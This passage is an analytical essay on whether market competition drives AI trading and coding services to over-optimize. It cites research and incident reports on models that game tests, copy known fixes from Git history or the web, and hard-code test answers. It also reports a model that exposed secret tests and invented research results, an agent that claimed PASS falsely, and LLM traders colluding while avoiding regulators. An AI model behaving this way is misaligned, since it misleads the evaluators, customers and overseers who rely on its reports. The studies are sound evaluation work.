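Other trading services compete on prediction, where the advantage may not last either. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) found that hedge funds using AI outperformed other hedge funds at first, but that their lead shrank over time, even for the earliest adopters. Imitation by rivals could explain the decline, but so could several other changes in the market. The returns of AI funds also moved together less than those of other funds, which is some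 evidence against the fear that AI will lead everyone to make the same trades.

### Knight Capital and the limits on trading systems

Even firms racing each other put limits on their trading systems. A position limit caps how much of a security the firm may hold. Pre-trade checks block orders that are too large or badly priced before they leave the firm, and a kill switch stops all of a system's orders at once. Capital rules require the firm to keep enough of its own money to absorb losses.

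A 2012 failure at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, shows what can happen when such controls are missing. According to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2013), Knight had left an unused function in its order-routing software and broke that function in 2005 by moving a piece of code. In July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some customer orders triggered the old function. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

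During a 45-minute malfunction, Knight's order router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight traded 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million. The firm had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and it had not connected the account that received the trades to its automated controls on total exposure. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but nobody acted on them.

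The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what the malfunction had already cost. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A firm that trades with its own money therefore has a strong reason to want limits even without a regulator. However, Knight's loss came from a faulty router, not from optimizing a score too strongly, so the case shows only why firms want protection against errors.

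Competition on speed can still make such errors more likely, because every check takes time. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argue that a market without the speed race would give firms no incentive to use faster but less reliable code. The SEC's market access rule, which Knight had broken, weakens that incentive by requiring all brokers with direct access to an exchange to control their risks, so complying puts a broker at less of a disadvantage to its rivals.

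Limits of this kind mostly restrict what the service can do without reducing how strongly it optimizes. Suppose a trading service finds ten opportunities, each of which ties up $1 million. The best has an expected profit of $1,000, the next $900, and so on down to $100. With $10 million available, the service can take all ten for an expected profit of $5,500, so ranking them adds nothing. Under a position limit of $3 million, choosing three at random would bring an average of $1,650, while choosing the best three would bring $2,700. The limit therefore makes good predictions worth $1,050 more than guesswork.

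The limit also cuts the firm's possible losses and halves its expected profit, so the firm may spend less on the whole system. Overall, the limit could raise or lower optimization strength. Its effect on latency arbitrage is probably slight, because a firm that earns £2 a race and resells immediately seldom holds enough shares to reach a position limit.

### Removing the reward for speed

Budish and colleagues propose changing the contest to a frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects all orders that arrive within, for example, a tenth of a second, treats them as simultaneous, and fills them at a single price. In the example above, the market maker would usually have time to withdraw its offer. If it failed to, the trading firms would have to outbid one another for the shares, and the price would rise toward £10.05. The market maker would then receive most of the 4p that the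 fastest firm now takes.

A lead of 10 millionths of a second would matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before the auction closed. With auctions every tenth of a second, that would happen about once in 10,000 times, so firms would have little reason to compete for that kind of speed. They would still have strong reason to predict prices well. Optimization would therefore stay strong but shift toward prediction, which may help investors.

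*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. But *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that the major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions. A trading firm can't make this change alone, because if it gives up speed on a continuous exchange, faster firms take the profit.

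### Algorithms that learn not to compete

The speed race harms investors because firms compete too hard. Trading and pricing algorithms could also harm them by learning to compete less. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with simulated sellers that set their prices by Q-learning. This method keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation. After every round, the algorithm updates one entry:

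new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α is the weight on the latest experience and δ is the weight on future profit. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random.

In the main experiment, two algorithmic sellers each chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round. Each seller had to learn 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each of 225 situations. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Over 1,000 sessions, they typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one seller undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

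Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) moved the experiment to a financial market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their Q-learning traders receive an asset's true value as input and trade against people who don't know it. Suppose two such traders can buy an asset worth $12 more than its usual price, and each unit they order raises the price by $1.

| | Each orders | Price rises by | Profit per unit | Profit of each |
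|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 4 | $8 | $4 | $16 |
| Acting as a cartel | 3 | $6 | $6 | $18 |

Each trader has an incentive to cheat on a cartel, since ordering 4 units while the other orders 3 would earn it $20 and leave the other with $15. The algorithms still learned to limit their orders. In a market with little random trading, they captured about three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make, which put their profits about 10 per cent above the competitive level. This hurt other investors because the market became less liquid and prices became less informative about asset values.

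Dou and colleagues found two reasons the algorithms traded cautiously. When there was little random trading, a large price movement showed that somebody had traded aggressively, and the algorithms responded by trading aggressively themselves. The prospect of this punishment kept orders small. When random trading was heavy, prices were too noisy to reveal aggressive trading, but the algorithms still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If an aggressive trade met with bad luck, the algorithm badly underestimated its value, rarely tried it again, and so never corrected the estimate. Good luck made the algorithm overestimate a trade, but it then repeated the trade until the estimate became realistic. Over time, only the cautious trades were left.

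These causes have opposite implications for the commercial argument. Collusion by faulty learning comes from optimization that is too weak, whereas collusion by punishment comes from successful optimization and damages the market even though each algorithm is only trying to make money on its own narrow task. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show a similar weakness in pricing algorithms that don't remember past rounds. With enough experimentation, these algorithms should eventually reach competitive prices, but this can take extremely long. A provider that built a better learner might therefore end collusion by faulty learning but make collusion by punishment possible.

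A serious objection to all these experiments is that the algorithms learn slowly. The traders in Dou and colleagues' simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their behaviour stabilized. At one round a second, that would take between eight months and nearly 1,600 years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that their sellers also learned slowly. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern method to reduce the learning time from about a million rounds to 50,000, which would take about six years if prices changed every hour. In 36 per cent of his tests, the threat of punishment made undercutting unprofitable.

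Firms can shorten the wait by training their algorithms in simulated markets, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites earlier work in which collusion broke down when the algorithms met opponents they had not trained with. If two firms train their systems separately, the systems may therefore compete rather than collude. It is also unclear how many firms use similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing.

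In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be any without agreement or intent. That question matters for the law, but other investors lose the same amount whether or not we call it collusion.

Evidence from real markets comes mainly from retail prices. Frick summarizes a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2023), in which profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms. When only one station adopted them, margins did not change significantly. The rise took a couple of years, much less time than expected from the early simulations, so the stations' software may have worked differently from the simulated algorithms. Goldstein (2026) told a European Central Bank forum that data limitations hinder such studies of trading. He also described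 newer simulations in which algorithms that plan ahead inflate a bubble together and then sell.

### Language models as traders

Language models do not need millions of rounds to learn how a market works, so the objection about speed may not apply to them. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded over 30 rounds. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight. When an authority figure pressed them for more profit, they colluded sooner and more strongly, and tended to put profit ahead of avoiding the regulator's attention. The pressure increased collusion without changing the sellers' task, which is close to what the commercial argument predicts when a firm demands better results from a narrow service.

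However, high prices alone are poor evidence of collusion between language models. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested three groups of models from two providers and found that none fully reached the competitive price. The smallest model came closest, though the experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of size. Some of the high prices in the 2025 experiment could therefore reflect poor trading, but that would not easily explain why the sellers colluded more when someone demanded higher profits.

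## Do coding services show the pattern?

A trading firm can read its profit from its accounts, but a software firm has no single number that shows whether a program does what its users need. Developers of coding services therefore use automated tests as a proxy. A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result, so repeating it takes very few resources and no human judgment. However, the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include.

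### Training on tests

Much of the training uses bugs that human programmers have already fixed. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the usual procedure.

1. The model's developer copies a public software project and resets it to its state just before a programmer fixed a certain bug.
2. The model reads a description of the bug, then searches and edits the code until it considers the work finished.
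3. The developer runs hidden tests on the result. These fail on the old code and pass on the human programmer's fix.
4. If the tests pass, the model earns a reward, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to act the same way on later tasks.

The copy of a project that a model is given to debug may still contain the fix. Most projects record their changes with a program called Git, and resetting a project to an earlier state does not delete the later changes from Git's storage. A model that finds the fix there can copy it, pass the tests and earn the full reward. If a bug is too hard for the model to solve, only the attempts that find the stored fix earn any reward, so training teaches the model to look for it.

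Developers have reported this pattern in their own training runs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 60 training environments that gave the model some form of the reference answer. In one collection of coding tasks, 11 of the 19 full rewards came from fetching material over the network. In another, after the developers removed the later changes from Git, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or its fix from GitHub. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to write a missing function but copied a finished version from a leftover folder.

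Both teams closed the leaks they found. They had good reason to, because a model that has learned to look up old fixes will be less useful on a bug that nobody has fixed. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, concludes that rewarding the outcome is no longer enough and that developers must also consider how the model reached it. So developers don't accept whatever raises the score, although they can only remove the leaks they notice.

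### Competing on benchmarks

Few buyers can test every coding service extensively on their own projects, so providers publish scores on shared benchmarks, which work much like the training tasks. For example, Augment Code advertised that its service Auggie ranked first on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 tasks. The company credited its lead over Cursor and Claude Code to better retrieval of the relevant code.

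Customers can switch coding services quickly and easily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose programmers mainly used Cursor in early 2025. Claude Code arrived around the middle of that year and soon became dominant, and the company dropped Cursor in February 2026. The paper does not report whether better results were the reason, so the case does not show what causes customers to switch.

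A provider can raise its published score by publishing only its best result, even if its service hasn't improved. Suppose a firm privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and luck makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the highest score will be 2.3 points above the versions' real level. The best published score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs, rose by only 6 points in the six months before February 2026. At that rate, a gain of 2.3 points from luck would look like more than two months of progress.

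That benchmark had a more serious problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent), usually because the tests required something that was not in the task description. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct program that gave the function another name would fail.

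A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, which left little room for honest improvement. A model could score higher by reproducing original fixes it had memorized, because the projects are public and their code is often in the training text. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included the name of a parameter that the tests required but the description left out. OpenAI probed models from Anthropic and Google and found that they could also reproduce fixes or task wording from the benchmark.

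OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Leading models went from passing 23.3 per cent of that benchmark's tasks to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that passed 80.3 per cent of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests rejected correct programs, but in 9.4 per cent of all tasks the reviewing engineers thought the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

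OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral judge, but here it was retracting its own advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from project histories. So the industry does replace faulty proxies, but scores on this benchmark had more than tripled before it did.

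### Looking up the answer

The most detailed figures on copying come from Cursor, which makes its own coding model, Composer 2.5, and competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63 per cent of its successful attempts, mostly from the public web.

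Cursor then sealed the project histories, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7 to 54.0. Opus had retrieved the answer in about 55 per cent of all tasks but lost only 14 points when retrieval was blocked, so it could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks itself.

Jain also gives results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, at several effort settings. A higher setting lets the model do more work on each task, so the effort setting is a fair measure of optimization strength at run time.

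| Model and effort setting | Score with open access | Score with restricted access | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.5 | 74.4 | 5.2 |
| Opus 4.8, highest | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, very high | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6, highest | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

Raising Opus 4.8 from its lowest to its highest setting added 11.7 points with open access and 7.7 with restricted access. Harder optimization made the service better at the real task, but about a third of the apparent gain came from better access to answers. The drop in score from restricting access did not grow steadily with the setting, since it was smaller at the middle settings than at the lowest.

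A buyer who compared the published open-access scores would choose Composer 2.5, the weaker service, over Opus 4.6. With restricted access, Opus 4.6 scores more than four points higher. In this comparison, the second premise of the commercial argument holds for the proxy but not for the true value.

One objection is that looking up a fix isn't always cheating. A programmer who finds and uses an existing repair has served the customer well. The scores mislead only buyers who use them to predict how the service will handle new bugs. Cursor also has an interest in discrediting public benchmarks, because it promotes its own benchmark, built on private code. Still, it published a larger drop for its own model than for its competitor's, and other work is consistent with its findings. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one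 model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

Gui tested whether models would look for answers that were not there. Gui chose 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system. The models had no internet access, and the projects' history contained no later changes. Nearly every model looked for answers anyway, especially on the hardest tasks. They typically began with honest work, turned to the project's history when they got stuck, and sometimes went on to search the whole disk for a newer copy of the code.

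Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, given what developers report about such environments, but the experiment did not compare models trained with and without leaks. Some of the searches may also have been legitimate. Gui's most serious category includes listing the software packages installed on the machine, which is sensible when the task is to repair a package.

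### Passing the tests without finishing the program

A service can also fail a customer by building only what the tests check, without looking anything up. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data-reading tool to an operating-system kernel. The coding agent could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group results in another, while a hidden test would do both in a single query.

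Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests were often much lower. Claude Code's were 43 to 48 points lower, whichever of three search methods guided it. The largest gaps grew with program size, by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines that mostly stored the answers to the visible tests.

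Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. An agent that tries and fails to make two features work together has written a faulty program, but it has not cheated. The difference hardly matters to the customer, since in both cases the visible tests pass but the product doesn't work.

More capable models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, so gains in capability brought real value. Giving the same agent more search steps did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. This resembles over-optimization but doesn't prove it, because the gap also widens when both scores improve but the visible one improves faster. Greater capability may also reduce one problem while worsening another, since stronger models build more complete programs, but in Cursor's tests the newer Claude models also relied more on fixes they had found.

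### One model with three scores

METR, the evaluation group that examined the attack on Hugging Face, usually summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half of the time. A two-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* stresses that the horizon does not measure how long the model can run.

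In June, METR (2026) reported that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same test software. In some tasks, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts.

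| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both use the same attempts. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating didn't help much, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, it did not think the model was far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, but METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

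OpenAI acknowledged in the system card, a document that accompanies a new model, that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and made up research results, as R&D World reports. It still released the model, so a record rate of detected cheating did not keep a coding service off the market. METR adds that the rate depends partly on the wording of the instructions. Cursor similarly found that the model attempted to cheat more when told to keep working without stopping. The simulated traders likewise colluded more when someone pressed them for profit.

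### More code and what it is worth

If customers were mostly paying for test scores, one would expect AI to increase the amount of code more than its usefulness. The software company that He and colleagues studied allows a check on this, because its chief technology officer set a numerical target. In June 2025 he asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it makes the change part of the program.)

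Developers' output at the company nearly doubled or more than doubled, depending on the measure. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adoption, allowing for changes that affected everyone, and estimate that AI raised output by 46 per cent at the usage levels of April 2026. This estimate may be off because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

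The developers do not seem to have gamed the target. If they had split their work into smaller pieces, the median pull request would probably have shrunk, but it grew from 35 to 61 lines. The company also did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before. These measures are coarse and would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain next year. The researchers say their checks do not show the value of the added code.

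The cost is easier to see. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company was buying far more optimization, both in total and per pull request. Part of the increase came from developers switching to Claude Code from another tool, so it overstates the rise in total spending on AI.

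In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take on whole tasks alone. They estimated the effect of each generation by comparing developers who adopted a tool with similar developers from a year earlier.

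With all three generations of coding tools, developers made 180 per cent more commits (recorded changes to a program), worked on 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases (finished versions that users can install). These figures slightly exaggerate the contrast between commits and releases, because the estimate for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish software directly, as Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Without those agents, the increase in commits is 140 per cent, still far above the 30 per cent increase in releases.

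Interactive agents show the same narrowing. They raised the number of lines written by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. When one stage of production speeds up much more than the next, most of the extra work waits at the slower stage.

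They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps grew moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may be.

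The two studies show a proxy growing much faster than the value behind it, as in the early part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models. Neither study shows that harder optimization made software worse. Coding is also an imperfect example of the fifth step of the commercial argument, because the task has broadened from completing a line of code to taking on whole assignments.

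### Do customers notice?

Buyers of coding services are in a stronger position than viewers of advertisements because they use the product themselves and know when a program crashes. In *Agent audit regression*, a customer complained on Cursor's forum that the company's model had said work passed when stricter checks found serious faults, and called the service unusable. An employee replied that "PASS" was just text the model had generated, not the result of a mechanical check. This single complaint does not show how many customers notice such faults or leave because of them.

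If coding services show the pattern, developers should be reducing how often their models exploit flaws in tasks, and independent tests give some support for that. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured this behaviour in tasks that required software tools. The rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models, with no detected exploits, also completed more tasks than GPT-4o, which had a rate of 0.9 per cent.

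*EvilGenie* (2025) found that test-gaming by Anthropic's reasoning models had declined over time, and that every model gamed the tests far more when the problem was ambiguous. It warned that the decline might only mean that models had moved their cheating to harder tasks. Cursor's later results seem to support this warning. Opus 4.6 scored less than one point lower on SWE-Bench Pro when it could not access the answers, but Opus 4.8, a newer Anthropic model, scored 14 points lower.

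Customers may also become less able to notice flaws in the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers took on more of the work and by the end examined about 84 per cent of changes. A coding service that learns to satisfy an AI reviewer has one more proxy to optimize, and fewer people are reading closely enough to notice when the reviewer approves bad code.

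## Do buyers prefer reliability, low cost and predictability?

Checking a service's work takes time, so a business that can't check everything has good reason to prefer a service that needs little checking. The main reply to the commercial argument uses this point to dispute the first premise, that buyers compare providers by results. On this view, a hospital or an insurer wants dependable output at a known price, and will turn down a small gain in performance that costs too much or makes the output less predictable.

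Suppose an insurer tries two services on 1,000 claims a day. The first handles 940 correctly and marks 100 as doubtful, including 50 of the 60 it got wrong. Staff check the marked claims at $5 each. The second handles 970 correctly but marks none. If each uncaught mistake costs $100, checks and mistakes cost the insurer $1,500 a day with the first service and $3,000 with the second. The second would need 98.5 per cent accuracy to match the first service's cost. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to choose the less accurate service, even if it doesn't care about AI safety.

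### Products that exceed what buyers can use

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that firms often improve their products faster than their customers' needs grow. A product that was once too weak eventually does more than most customers can use, a situation he called performance oversupply. Customers then stop paying extra for performance and choose the most reliable product. When several products are reliable enough, they choose by convenience, and finally by price.

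One of his examples is insulin. Eli Lilly spent heavily on a genetically engineered insulin that was purer than insulin from animals, and charged more for it. Most patients were satisfied with the older kind and saw little reason to pay more. Lilly's competitor Novo sold an insulin pen that made injections easier, and patients paid more for that.

If AI services follow this course, threshold payoffs will become common and competition for higher scores will weaken. But Christensen's account doesn't establish when a market reaches oversupply, and customers' needs can grow along with the product, as when faster computers led people to edit video at home. Whether AI services have reached that point therefore has to be judged from what their buyers do now.

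### How businesses use AI agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) describes how AI agents for businesses work, according to the people who build them. Its main results come from interviews with 20 teams and from the 86 survey responses, out of 306, that concerned systems in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so the headline figures are based on fewer responses.

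| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a human intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| The team uses an off-the-shelf model with written instructions and no further training | 70% | 20 interviews |
| Humans check the output | 74% | 31 survey responses |

The abstract describes the last group as depending "primarily" on human evaluation. The data do not establish this, because respondents could name several methods and 52 per cent also used a language model as a judge.

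Even so, the agents in this study have limited autonomy. Nearly half took fewer than five steps before a human intervened. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had fixed the order of the tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Other teams let an agent write reports about a fault but not change the running system. Pan and colleagues conclude that organizations deliberately give up some capability to keep control.

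The same teams did not economize on the model itself. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, which only their developers or licensed partners can run, and ten of those named leading models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Engineers typically tried the most powerful models they could get and kept the one that worked best on their task. They said running costs were negligible compared with the wages of the doctors or senior engineers whose time the agent saved. Speed mattered little too, since 66 per cent of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. These buyers wanted a strong model in a tightly controlled system, so the study gives much more support to the claim that buyers prefer reliability than to the claim that they prefer low cost.

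Teams had one reason to avoid the newest model. They adjust their instructions and checks to a particular model's behavior, and an upgrade can stop these from working. One team kept older models running beside the new ones for this reason. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also found continued use of older versions in a sample of requests for models that anyone can download, where DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together received more requests than the later DeepSeek-V3.2.

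Pan and colleagues' sample is not representative of businesses in general. They recruited people through their own professional networks, a Berkeley conference and an online course, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They also looked for successful deployments, so the study can't show whether failed projects used fewer controls. The data date from April to November 2025, and businesses may well let current models take more steps than the study found.

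It is also hard to tell whether buyers limit agents by preference or as a temporary workaround. A team may stop its agent after ten steps because it values human control, or because the agent tends to make mistakes after that. In the second case, the team will raise the limit as soon as a provider offers a model that can reliably take more steps. Pan and colleagues think human oversight could last as a deliberate choice, but their respondents mostly described the technical problems that such limits help to manage. The largest group, 38 per cent, ranked technical performance as their top challenge, which includes reliability and the ability to serve more users. Only 17 per cent chose compliance and 3 per cent governance.

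### How far reliability has improved

If buyers reward reliability, one would expect providers to supply more of it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this with twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
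- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as refunding too much money, and how serious the breaches are.

The metric for consistent outcomes shows why accuracy alone is not enough. Its value for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 per cent of attempts. One always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The other solves each task in three out of five attempts, so it scores 0.04. A business can give the first agent the tasks it handles well and keep the others for staff, but it can't do that with the second. However, a high score does not imply competence, because an agent that fails every time also scores 1.

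Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another, τ-bench. Each model did every task five times under identical conditions, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberately broken tools.

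Over these two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Models became much better at predicting their overall success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

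The paper gives no single figure for the lag, but the results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* show its size. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
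| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The more accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the other, but its shortfall from perfect reliability is still about half the other's. Nearly all of the improvement in reliability is in predictability, which is partly a result of accuracy, since an agent that is usually right can safely be confident. The two agents hardly differ in consistency, which is what a business would notice when it runs the same job every day.

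Rabanser and colleagues stress that capability and reliability are separate properties, but in the tracker's results the two are closely related. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.9. The most reliable agent scored 0.87 for reliability and was 74.6 per cent accurate, while the three more accurate agents had reliability scores of 0.84 to 0.86. A buyer who cared only about reliability would therefore have chosen a different agent from a buyer who cared only about accuracy, but not a very different one.

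The newest models on the tracker (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) were all clearly more accurate than earlier models. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker includes 26 customer-service tasks, which is very few. It also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, so a provider's own product might do better.

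These results are a problem for the reply. Buyers say they care about reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Yet providers improved accuracy much more than reliability. Consistency may be harder to improve, or buyers may be unable to pay for reliability because published scores don't show it. Many buyers may also accept an unreliable service if it is capable enough. Coding assistants became popular despite their inconsistency because programmers could review each suggestion before using it.

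### What buyers pay for

Purchases are better evidence than surveys. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies how firms buy access to language models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word.

Most buyers did not use the strongest model. When requests are ranked by the benchmark ability of the model they went to, even one at the 90th percentile used a model well below the best available. Programmers used models close to the frontier, but people who wanted translation or role-play mostly chose much weaker ones. Demirer and colleagues conclude that, for these uses, the extra ability of the leading models did not seem to justify the price. This is what performance oversupply would look like, and it appears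 in translation, which Drexler gives as an example of a bounded service.

Most buyers did not use the cheapest adequate model either. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar benchmark results, yet they processed less than 30 per cent of the tokens throughout 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) attributes this to what vendors provide with closed models. A bank or hospital needs rules for handling data, dependable capacity and a company it can sue, and a downloaded file provides none of these. Buyers were paying extra for assurance, which is consistent with the reply, although some of the premium may reflect quality that the benchmarks did not measure.

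*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of a token fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. It also reports that the market became less concentrated over three years, moving from the equivalent of about two equal firms to about five. The paper dates a change in the price trend to May 2024 and attributes the later decline to competition, but its statistical test shows only that the trend changed.

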